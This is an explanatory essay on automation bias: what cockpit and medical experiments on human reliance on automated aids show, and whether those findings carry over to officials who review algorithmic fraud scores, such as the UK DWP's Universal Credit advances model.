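# Do psychological findings on reliance on automated aids apply to government use of algorithms?

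## What is an automated aid, and why ask whether laboratory findings apply to government?

An automated aid is a machine that monitors a situation or recommends a decision while a person keeps the power to act. Examples include cockpit warning systems and software that alerts doctors to dangerous drug combinations. Psychologists have run experiments on how people use such aids since the 1990s, at first mostly in simulated cockpits. They have found that people often miss problems the aid fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Government agencies now give their officials similar aids. Scholars cite the cockpit findings to predict how those officials will behave, and European lawmakers wrote the psychologists' term "automation bias" into the EU's AI Act. Whether officials behave as predicted is an open empirical question.

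### A benefits official and a fraud score

Take an official who decides requests for an advance on a welfare benefit. On one side of her screen is the claimant's file, with identity documents, bank details, a tenancy agreement and notes of a phone call. On the other side is a number between 0 and 100, the software's estimate of the risk that the request is fraudulent. Any score above 70 comes with a recommendation to refuse. She can follow the recommendation or decide against it. (The official, her cases and all the figures attached to her are invented for illustration.)

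She has real counterparts at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which uses such software for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a supervised machine learning classifier, a program that has learned from labelled past cases how to sort new ones. The classifier assesses requests for advances before they are paid. According to DWP's fairness assessment of the model, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, which works out to roughly £570 each.

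The score on the official's screen is an example of *algorithmic advice*, which is a score, flag or recommendation that software gives to a person who decides a case. Political scientists would call the official a *street-level bureaucrat*, a public employee who decides individual cases with some discretion. *Reliance* means acting on the aid's output, or taking the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. An *override* is a decision against the aid's recommendation. Neither term implies criticism. The agency bought the software so that officials would rely on it, and reliance becomes *overreliance* only when the aid is wrong.

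Automation bias is the habit of using an aid's output instead of searching and checking for oneself, and so repeating the aid's errors. *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of mistake. Skitka's *Automation*, a 1998 final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, defines them for cockpits, but the definitions fit the benefits office with little change.

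An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. Suppose a request scores 9. The file contains a recent payslip from the job the claimant reports having lost, but no flag appears, so the official does not look and pays the advance. A *commission error* is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or against better evidence. Suppose another request scores 84 because several claims came from one address, and a letter in the file shows that the address is a hostel for homeless people. The official commits the error if she refuses the request without opening the letter, or if she reads it and refuses anyway because the score is high. Skitka's definition covers both cases, but an instruction to open every document would help only with the unopened letter.

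*Complacency* is monitoring an aid less closely than its actual reliability warrants. How much monitoring is warranted depends on how much harm a mistake does, as well as how often the aid makes one. Suppose one high score in twenty is wrong, and a full reading of the file takes fifteen minutes and always exposes the mistake. Officials would then spend five hours reading twenty files to prevent one honest claimant from being refused. An agency will call an official who skips the reading complacent if it thinks preventing that refusal is worth five hours, and efficient if it doesn't.

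Agreement with the machine is poor evidence of bias. If an official follows the score in 95 of 100 cases, she may have read every file and found the score right 95 times, or she may have read none. An experimenter can tell these apart by planting errors and counting how many people catch them, but an agency usually has only the rate of agreement.

### Advice and automatic decisions

All of this assumes that a person makes the decision. The legal magazine Counsel distinguishes algorithmic processes that make decisions with some human input, often called "human-in-the-loop" systems, from those that run without any. If software refused the advance and sent the letter itself, no official could over-rely on it. Any mistakes would come entirely from the software and the people who built and approved it, so research on reliance would not explain them.

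The DWP describes its model as an adviser. According to its *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025), the model makes no automated decisions, and a member of staff reviews the information on each request it rates as high risk before approving or declining the request. A spokesperson quoted in Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* said that the tool "does not replace human judgement". That may be correct about who has the power to decide, but it leaves open how staff use that power. Officials have the same power whether they read each file to the end or sign every recommended refusal unread.

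Another difference is that the invented official sees every request, whatever its score, while the British DWP model refers only high-risk requests to staff for this review. The DWP reviewer therefore has many chances to make commission errors but few to make omission errors. When the model underrates a fraudulent request, the miss results from the design of the process, not from anyone's lack of vigilance.

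### From air traffic control to automation bias

People were studying how to divide work between humans and machines long before machine learning. In 1951, ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University drew up a research plan for American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns under changing conditions, improvising, drawing on relevant memories to reach a judgement, and reasoning from particular cases to general principles. Machines were better at speed and power, routine work, computation, short-term storage of information, and doing many things at once. Engineers still call this a "Fitts list". The report includes the caveat that nobody could foresee what machines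 might later do, and some of the human advantages it listed now look doubtful.

Their remarks on monitoring have held up better. Fitts and colleagues sketched several possible systems, from fully automatic control without operators to control by people with good displays and computers to assist them. The benefits official with her score is close to the assisted end. The psychologists worried about an arrangement in between, where the machine does the work and a person watches for failures. They wrote that long inactivity leaves people bored and inattentive, and called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for anyone who has to stay alert. They proposed that machines monitor people instead, for example with equipment that stops a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A benefits office does something similar if its software blocks any advance above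 the legal maximum.

Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, wrote in his foreword that readers might dispute the claim that humans are poor monitors, and he wanted research to settle it. He also passed on a reviewer's warning against treating the human operator as another machine, because people's actions depend on much more than the information they receive. That warning is also relevant to anyone who wants to apply laboratory findings to a welfare office.

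Three decades later Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the same division of labour in chemical plants and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who distrusts human operators automates as much as possible and leaves them an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators must then step in when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest, with skills that have decayed through lack of use. The rest of the time they monitor the equipment. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge held that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what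 they are.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot follow the computation in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak for the job, it is a doubtful standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's answers.

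The half-hour limit applies to people watching a quiet display, so it does not describe the benefits official, who is busy with one file after another. The problem of checking fits her case much better. If the agency uses the model because it picks up patterns that no official would notice, she cannot confirm those patterns by reading the file. But unlike the operator in Bainbridge's example, she can get evidence from outside the system by telephoning the claimant or asking the hostel for confirmation. Checking the model is impossible for her only to the extent that she has no evidence beyond what the software has already used.

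Bainbridge also allows that people may not always defer to the machine. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the work. The equivalent in government would be an official who distrusts an algorithm's score and laboriously works around it.

### What social psychology added

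In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier at NASA Ames gave the subject a new name, automation bias, and new explanations. Their experiments tested students and pilots on simulated flight tasks with an imperfect aid. They were interested in more than aviation from the start. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) discussed flight computers alongside the automation of nuclear power plants, and Skitka added medical diagnosis.

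Earlier work had dealt mainly with attention, skill and equipment design. Skitka added ideas about how people save mental effort and how they behave when others share a task. One was the *heuristic*, a mental shortcut that usually gives good answers but gives bad ones in predictable circumstances. On this view, following the aid is a shortcut like any other, and is sensible as long as the aid is right.

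Another was *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did when working alone, and made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen. This result is awkward for agencies, because the usual response to a risky decision is to add a second signature. But Skitka also notes that the presence of other people can improve performance, particularly on familiar tasks, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a second official would make decisions better or worse.

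*Diffusion of responsibility* is the related idea that people feel less responsible for an outcome when others share the responsibility. Skitka extended it to machines by asking participants whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for parts of the task. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) makes a similar argument about military software and adds that the danger grows when users see the interface as a legitimate authority. Government staff seem likely to see an official score with their department's name on it this way.

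The last borrowed concept was *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone else. Researchers took it up mainly as a possible remedy for inattention. If people pay less attention because they feel the machine is responsible, making them answer for the result might restore their attention.

### Effect, mechanism and remedy

Shared responsibility and formal accountability are common in public offices, so these ideas could apply to government. However, when Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran survey experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, they found no significant difference in how readily people followed an algorithm and a human expert. A laboratory finding has at least three parts: the size of an effect, the mechanism behind it and the remedy that worked. Each part can transfer, meaning hold with other people, tasks and institutions,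 without the others, so the question needs to be asked about each one separately.

The size is probably the least likely of these to carry over, since it depends on how often the aid fails. Suppose officials and laboratory participants both follow 40% of wrong recommendations. If the laboratory aid is wrong in 12 cases out of 100, participants make about five bad decisions per hundred cases. If the agency's aid is wrong in 2 out of 100, the same behaviour leads to fewer than one, a sixth as many.

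A mechanism found in the laboratory may also operate in government even if the size of its effect differs, and similar rates of reliance may have different causes. The benefits official might follow a wrong score to save time, because she believes the model knows better, or because her supervisor questions every override. The records would look the same in each case. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer support in health care, object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause before anyone has established one, and so invites the wrong correction. They note that training is a popular response but does not address all the causes. It will do little to help an official who already knows the score is unreliable but follows it because she fears her supervisor.

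Remedies therefore need their own tests, because a remedy that works in one setting can fail in a similar one. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that people who perceived themselves as accountable showed less of the bias. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it made no significant difference to performance. The two studies came from the same research programme and dealt with the same bias, and they differ from each other much less than a welfare office differs from a flight simulator.

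Several differences between the two settings could matter. One is who bears the harm from a mistake. A pilot who trusts a faulty instrument may die with the passengers, while a student in a simulator loses nothing. When a benefits official trusts a faulty score, the claimant goes without money for food and the official goes home as usual. Accountability also differs, because an agency's officials answer to supervisors, auditors, appeals bodies and the press, and these may not all encourage an official to check the algorithm's output. If her managers blame her for every fraud she lets through and never hear about the honest people she refuses, her safest course is to follow every high score. She may also take the blame for failures she could not have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final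 say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in 2026, applies the term to people who sign off the work of AI systems.

Workload limits how much the official can check, whatever she thinks of the score. Office norms determine whether colleagues see an override as good judgement or as a nuisance that needs a written explanation. The official may also never get the feedback that an experimenter can provide within minutes. If she refuses an honest claimant who then gives up, nothing in the file will show the mistake, and if the agency counts the refusal as a fraud prevented, her error will make the software look more accurate than it is.

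## What did the laboratory experiments find?

Experimenters can count hidden mistakes like this one because they plant them. In the best-known experiment on automation bias, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that failed twelve times. Skitka described the experiment in her 1998 report to NASA, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), it was the first study to directly compare the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help.

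### A flight with twelve planted faults

The participants were undergraduates earning course credit. Each sat alone in a cubicle, facing a 14-inch monitor divided into four panels. In one panel, the student used a joystick throughout to keep a symbol for the aircraft lined up with a circle that kept drifting. This task needed the most constant attention. Another panel held a map on which a pink square moved past red and blue triangles, and the student pressed a matching button at each triangle, as if radioing the aircraft's position to a tower. A third panel showed gauges. When a pointer entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press that gauge's button before the pointer returned to normal. If three gauges went red together, the student was supposed to press a separate reset button instead.

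The last panel displayed messages from the aid, which announced events and recommended a response. Forty students had the aid and forty worked without it.

After two practice runs, each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It gave no message about six events that needed a response, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student who saw a conflict therefore had no good reason to side with the aid.

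Skitka scored omission errors leniently, counting any response to an unannounced event, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing it. The average results per student were as follows.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly: correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce: missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 wrong directives: followed | 3.92 | not applicable |
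| All 100 events: correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong directives, which students followed 65% of the time on average, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. One student followed none of them, and almost a quarter of the group followed all six.

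Even so, the aid helped overall. Students with the aid made about 11 mistakes in 100 events, while those without it made about 16. The aided students got about 11 more of the ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the events where the aid failed. The two groups performed equally well on the joystick task, and the aided students found the session no easier than the others did.

In the abstract of the published paper, Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without automation outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect aid. According to the figures in the NASA report, that is true for the events the aid got wrong but false for all 100 events combined. Aviation Today reported the high error rates but not the overall scores. A manager who had read only the abstract or the article might reasonably have switched the aid off, which would have increased the students' total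 mistakes by almost half.

By a rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed in more than about one event in five. Each event the aid handled correctly gained the group about 0.13 of a correct response, and each failure lost it about 0.52, so the gains and losses cancel out when the aid fails in 20 events in 100. The calculation assumes that students would rely just as much on such a poor aid, which they might not. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. An agency that thinks wrongly refusing an honest claimant is worse than overpaying a dishonest one would need to weight the mistakes differently, and its break-even failure rate could be much lower.

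### Two discrepancies in the NASA report

In the discussion section of the 1998 report, Skitka gives the aided students a 65% accuracy rate on the six unannounced events, but their average of 2.44 misses works out to 59%. The lower figure must be right, because 3.56 correct responses on those events, plus 83.03 on the ordinary events and 2.08 on the wrong directives, add up to exactly the report's total of 88.67. The 65% is probably the commission error rate, copied into the wrong sentence. Aviation Today, which worked from the published paper, gives 41% for missed events and 65% for wrong directives followed.

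The other discrepancy affects how to interpret the result. After the flights, the aided students estimated how often the aid had missed an event and how often it had given a wrong directive. Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. On a plain reading, her table of correlations shows the opposite. The more failures a student estimated, the fewer errors that student made, with correlations of −0.32 and −0.35 for omission errors and −0.28 and −0.44 for commission errors.

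The table is more credible than the text because it agrees with the rest of the questionnaire. Students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate, or let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, made more errors of both kinds. The correlation between off-loading and commission errors was 0.66, the highest in the table. But these answers came from 39 people and were collected afterwards, so they don't establish what caused the errors. A good opinion of the aid may have led students not to check the gauges, but students who never checked them also had little chance of discovering that the aid was wrong, which could have left them with a good opinion of it.

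The students as a group underestimated the aid's accuracy. Its notices of events and its directives were each correct 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 81% for the notices and about 82% for the directives. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong directives. Warning people that an aid makes mistakes is therefore weak protection, at least if they already expect mistakes.

### A second person, an order and a lesson

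In another experiment in the 1998 report, Skitka tested whether two people would catch more of what the aid missed than one person would. The 144 students used the same simulator, with 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot held the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had to help watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Every crew had the aid, which again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

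The experimenters also told some crews that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others that they *must*. A third group was told that they must check and also received a short lesson on automation bias, which explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

On average the participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either figure. The lesson reduced the number of wrong directives that crews followed but had no effect on the number of events they missed. Crews who had the lesson followed 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Skitka and her co-authors reported the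 same pattern in the abstract of the published version.

It is surprising that adding a second person did not help. A miss rate of 1.85 in six is about 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Real pairs are never fully independent, but an improvement of that size should have been easy to detect. Perhaps the co-pilots were absorbed in their multiplication, or perhaps each member of a pair left the watching to the other or to the aid. The results do not show which explanation is right. A co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more, but in a benefits office, the colleague who adds a second signature usually has a caseload too.

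The lesson cut commission errors by about a third, but crews who had it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Part of the improvement may have come from the accompanying order to check. Crews who had the lesson followed about 0.7 fewer wrong directives out of six, on average, than crews who received only the order. The students flew soon after the lesson, so the experiment does not show whether they would have remembered it a month later.

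One plausible reason why a lesson might help with wrong directives but not with missed events is that a directive appears at a definite moment, and seeing it can remind people to check. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears, so they would have to scan constantly. If this is right, similar training could make the benefits official more careful with a request that scores 84 without making her look any harder at one that scores 9.

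### Repetitions in medicine

Most of the later evidence on automation bias comes from health care, where software suggests diagnoses and warns about prescriptions. In their systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) screened 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. They calculated that incorrect advice from clinical decision support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

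That 26% increase is far smaller than the one in the flight experiment, where students with the aid missed about fourteen times as many unannounced events as those without it, but much of the gap comes from how well people do unaided. A student who is watching a gauge almost never misses it turning red, so nearly every miss in the aided group is an extra one. Doctors often get difficult cases wrong without any software. Suppose they make a wrong decision in 40 of 100 cases on their own. A 26% increase brings the number to about 50, or ten extra wrong decisions for every hundred pieces of bad advice. The corresponding number in the flight experiment was 38, so the difference is real but much smaller than the ratios make it seem. Deciding whether a claimant is honest is surely closer to a difficult diagnosis than to reading a gauge.

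The flight experiments also kept people busy with several tasks at once, and human factors researchers had generally thought that this was when overreliance appeared. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the evidence and found automation bias in single tasks as well, typically diagnosis, where checking the aid's answer took a lot of mental effort. This makes the research more relevant to the benefits office, where the official deals with one request at a time but has to read a file and perhaps make a phone call to check a score.

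Lyell and Coiera also found that researchers reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few had tested whether errors were significantly more common than in a control condition without the aid. Researchers have therefore repeated the comparison that makes the flight experiment persuasive less often than the number of published papers suggests.

One study from the same year did repeat it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe in a simulated system with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. Correct alerts greatly reduced errors. When the software failed to warn of a problem, omission errors rose by 25% to 33%, depending on the condition, and when it raised a false alarm, the students accepted it in 52% to 66% of cases. The flight experiment also found a large benefit when the software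 was right and new errors when it was wrong. However, neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed the amount of bias. This fits poorly with the suggestion in Lyell and Coiera's review that bias increases with mental load, though the two publications share authors.

### Does experience protect people?

Medical students and the undergraduates in the simulator are beginners, but in 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers showed them a suggested category for each image and said it came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

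*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an employer who checked only those cases would have seen little advantage in experience. Experience made more difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group then rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

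Bad advice may have done less damage than the drop of sixty percentage points implies. The study compared images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, but did not measure how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Part of the drop may come from good suggestions improving the radiologists' performance. The study also gave ten correct suggestions followed immediately by a set in which nearly a third were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* therefore warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

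Studies with other designs found both the benefit and the errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee MRIs. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two cases in a hundred, to automation bias. That share was large only because the AI had helped the clinicians avoid so many other mistakes.

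Clinicians also accept wrong advice in real care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart recordings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and one case in ten led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. This acceptance rate is well below those in the flight and mammography experiments. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is a reason not to use laboratory percentages to predict how often people will accept wrong advice in practice.

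Research on newer AI systems still finds the effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a large language model let its wrong answers influence their diagnoses. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. They confirmed some older findings but argued that excessive trust and limited attention do not fully explain the effect. Professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the work needed to check an answer also mattered.

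Hiring is closer to government casework than medicine is. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on software that ranks job applicants, tested warnings about system errors and reminders of responsibility. In BrainFacts' summary of hiring research, telling people that they were responsible for the final decision made no difference, but they did better when they saw ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score. If that also holds for benefits decisions, a single number between 0 and 100 is a poor way to display the result.

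### Students, short sessions and perfect gauges

The flight experiment is strong evidence that the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused the omission errors. Both groups faced the same six events on the same display, and only the group with an aid missed many of them.

The case is weaker for commission errors, because students working without the aid received no wrong directives to follow. No group received the same directives from a human adviser, so we can't tell whether the students followed them because they came from a machine or would have done what anyone told them. Skitka's scenario studies only partly address this question. If people follow all advice in the same way, an agency that replaces its software with a human expert will have the same problem.

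The use of students is a smaller weakness than it first appears, because Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error among airline pilots in 1998, and the radiologists made them too. Experience is harder to define in a welfare office. A radiologist can often learn from later tests whether a suspicious image showed cancer, but a benefits official may never find out which of her refusals were wrong. Long service might therefore protect her less than it did the radiologists.

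A bigger difference between the experiments and government work is how long people use the aid. The students used theirs for little more than an hour. An official works with hers for months, and she could become better at spotting its typical mistakes or stop looking for them. An experiment completed in one sitting can't show which is more likely.

The students also had instruments they knew to be perfect, which no official has, so every commission error was unmistakable. In an office, the documents that contradict a score can be wrong as well. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fraud score is right 90% of the time, a supporting letter is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If half of all requests were fraudulent, then whenever a high score conflicted with a reassuring letter, the score would be right about 69% of the time, and the official would do better to follow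 it. If only one request in twenty were fraudulent, about 89% of the claimants with a high score and a reassuring letter would be honest, and following the score would usually be a mistake. The official would see the same score and letter in both cases. She would need to know how common fraud is among applicants to decide which to believe, and she may have no reliable way of finding out.

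## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why the students in the flight simulator followed many wrong directives that they could easily have checked. Other tasks may take up people's attention, checking may be too much work, people may believe that the machine is more likely to be right than they are, or they may feel that they share the responsibility with it. Some researchers doubt that people are always making a mistake, because checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible. The remedy depends on the cause. Giving an official fewer other tasks would help if she is distracted, but not if she thinks the software is more likely to be right than she is.

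### Attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four half-hour sessions, the participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

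When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people nothing to do except monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This is good evidence that competing tasks matter. It also counts against the older view that people are simply bad at watching displays where little happens, though the half-hour sessions may have ended before boredom set in. The experiment also suggests that people can become less watchful even when a machine is not very reliable. Some of those in the constant condition had a routine whose reliability was always low, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as quality.

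In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey applied the same explanation to decision aids, arguing that complacency and automation bias depend on similar attentional processes. Competing tasks draw both experts' and novices' attention away from the aid. The mammography experiment partly supports this explanation, since wrong suggestions misled experts too, but attention alone does not explain why those suggestions misled beginners much more often.

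More recent evidence on workload is less direct. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, put 17 military aviators through a simulated multitasking exercise. When prompted to switch on the automation, the aviators were more likely to do so if their mental workload was high. Switching on automation is different from accepting a wrong answer from it, and may have been the right choice, because the aviators' scores improved the more they used it. Parasuraman and Riley also say that workload affects how people monitor automation, as do the automation's reliability and consistency, but they warn that large individual differences make it hard to predict who will use it.

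Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose a rival account in which a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, so automation that leaves someone with too little to do can also make them less able to do it. If Young and Stanton are right, relieving officials of other work could make them worse at checking the machine. The 1993 experiment is evidence against this, at least over half an hour, because the people with the least to do were the ones who monitored well.

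In a benefits office, the attention explanation applies best when the software works in the background. An official who answers the phone while a system clears low-scoring requests, and who is supposed to notice any that look odd, is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks. The official in the invented example handles one file at a time, so distraction explains her mistakes less well.

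### Effort

Lyell and Coiera's review linked automation bias to the effort of verifying an answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied the effort directly in an experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions next to it, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves but presented them as extracted by an AI. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

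Having to enter a replacement figure changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. It discouraged them from rejecting figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for participants who didn't have to enter anything, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

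The machine in this experiment was not usually right, since four of the last seven tables, on which Beck and colleagues based their results, had wrong figures. With a more reliable aid, most figures would be correct, so people would have more chances to reject a good one. Making rejection laborious might then raise overall accuracy while letting through more of the rare errors that reviewers are meant to catch. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the process had improved.

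A smaller study suggests that people may check less as assistance improves. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), people labelling data with weak assistance used a "View More" function in 29% of tasks, while those with strong assistance used it in 17%. But only 35 people worked with assistance, and those with the stronger version may have had less reason to look further.

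Explanations of the software's output do not necessarily make checking easier. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an article about AI in government, cites Stanford University research showing that explanations reduce overreliance mainly when following them is easier than doing the task unaided and when users have a meaningful incentive to examine the output. A page of risk factors beside the fraud score could meet neither condition.

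Office systems can make checking harder. The letter from the hostel may be in a separate database with its own password, or the official may have to wait twenty minutes on the phone to reach the claimant. Beck and colleagues varied a different burden, that of disagreeing with the machine. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, the official has a reason to accept it even after she has read the file.

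### Authority

People may also follow an aid because they think it knows better. About 1,230 of the crowdworkers had answered questions on their attitudes to AI and automation in an earlier survey. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographics.

The result gives an agency limited help in choosing reviewers. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, and they were more accurate overall in an experiment where most of the figures were wrong. With an aid that was right 94% of the time, the same suspicion could easily have made them less accurate than the enthusiasts. The researchers also did not assign people their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may have made them better at the task.

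Other evidence suggests that people can rely on a machine without thinking highly of it. The students in the flight simulator relied on an aid whose accuracy they underestimated. Among the 17 aviators, neither general trust in technology nor trust reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. A sample this small can't rule out a modest relationship, but the result supports Ranes and colleagues' warning against using questionnaires alone to predict behaviour. Spatola also reports that in his experiments human expertise influenced people's judgements more than algorithmic expertise did. If so, people defer to experts in general and not especially to machines.

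Authority should matter most where staff have reasons to doubt their own judgment. The agency may have told them that the model outperforms caseworkers, or the score may draw on data they cannot see. A new recruit has few past cases of her own to compare with the score. An experienced official may be confident about a tenancy agreement but not know whether a pattern of bank transfers is suspicious, and she may defer to the software only on the transfers.

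### Shared responsibility

Skitka's comparison with social loafing implies instead that people who treat the aid as a member of the team may check less even when they have time, checking is easy and they doubt the aid's judgement. They leave the monitoring to the aid, as they might to a colleague.

The evidence that people make more errors when they shift responsibility to the machine is weaker. Skitka based this link on answers that students gave after the flights, when some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. Allwork.Space's *Treating AI like a coworker may be making employees less accountable* (2026) reports the claim that employees working with humanlike AI tools made less effort because they felt able to shift accountability to the technology. This trade publication's account gives little information about the size of the effect.

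Skitka's two-person crews and the students flying alone did not differ significantly in how much they missed, although the crews should have missed more if sharing responsibility weakens it. Having a second person to check may have offset the weaker sense of responsibility, or neither may have mattered.

Economists make a similar prediction based on incentives, without assuming that people see the machine as a teammate. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by Susan Athey and colleagues on how much authority to give an AI system. Giving it too much can reduce people's motivation. A human resources manager, for example, might put less effort into finding outstanding candidates.

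In a benefits office, many people might share responsibility for a decision. A data team built the model, a manager approved it, an official decides the request, a colleague adds a second signature, and an appeals body can correct the result. Each can reasonably assume that someone else is checking. The risk that nobody checks is greatest when procedures record that a case "has been reviewed" without naming who looked at the evidence.

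### When checking does not pay

All of these explanations assume that people check too little, but it is hard to say how much checking is enough. Neville Moray, a psychologist closely associated with this objection, wrote with Inagaki (2000) that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" for failing to detect signals (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Someone with several instruments to watch cannot look at all of them at once. Even a person who divided their attention perfectly would look less often at an instrument that rarely needs it, and would sometimes miss a failure there. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

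*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to determine whether complacency causes poor monitoring in a flight simulation with one automated task. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient monitoring strategy than they could have. But their strategy became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of their poor monitoring.

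A simple rule shows what is at stake for the benefits official. She gains from checking a recommendation if

(1 − r) × d × L > c

where *r* is the aid's reliability, *d* is the chance that a check will catch an error, *L* is what an uncaught error costs her, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by checking once.

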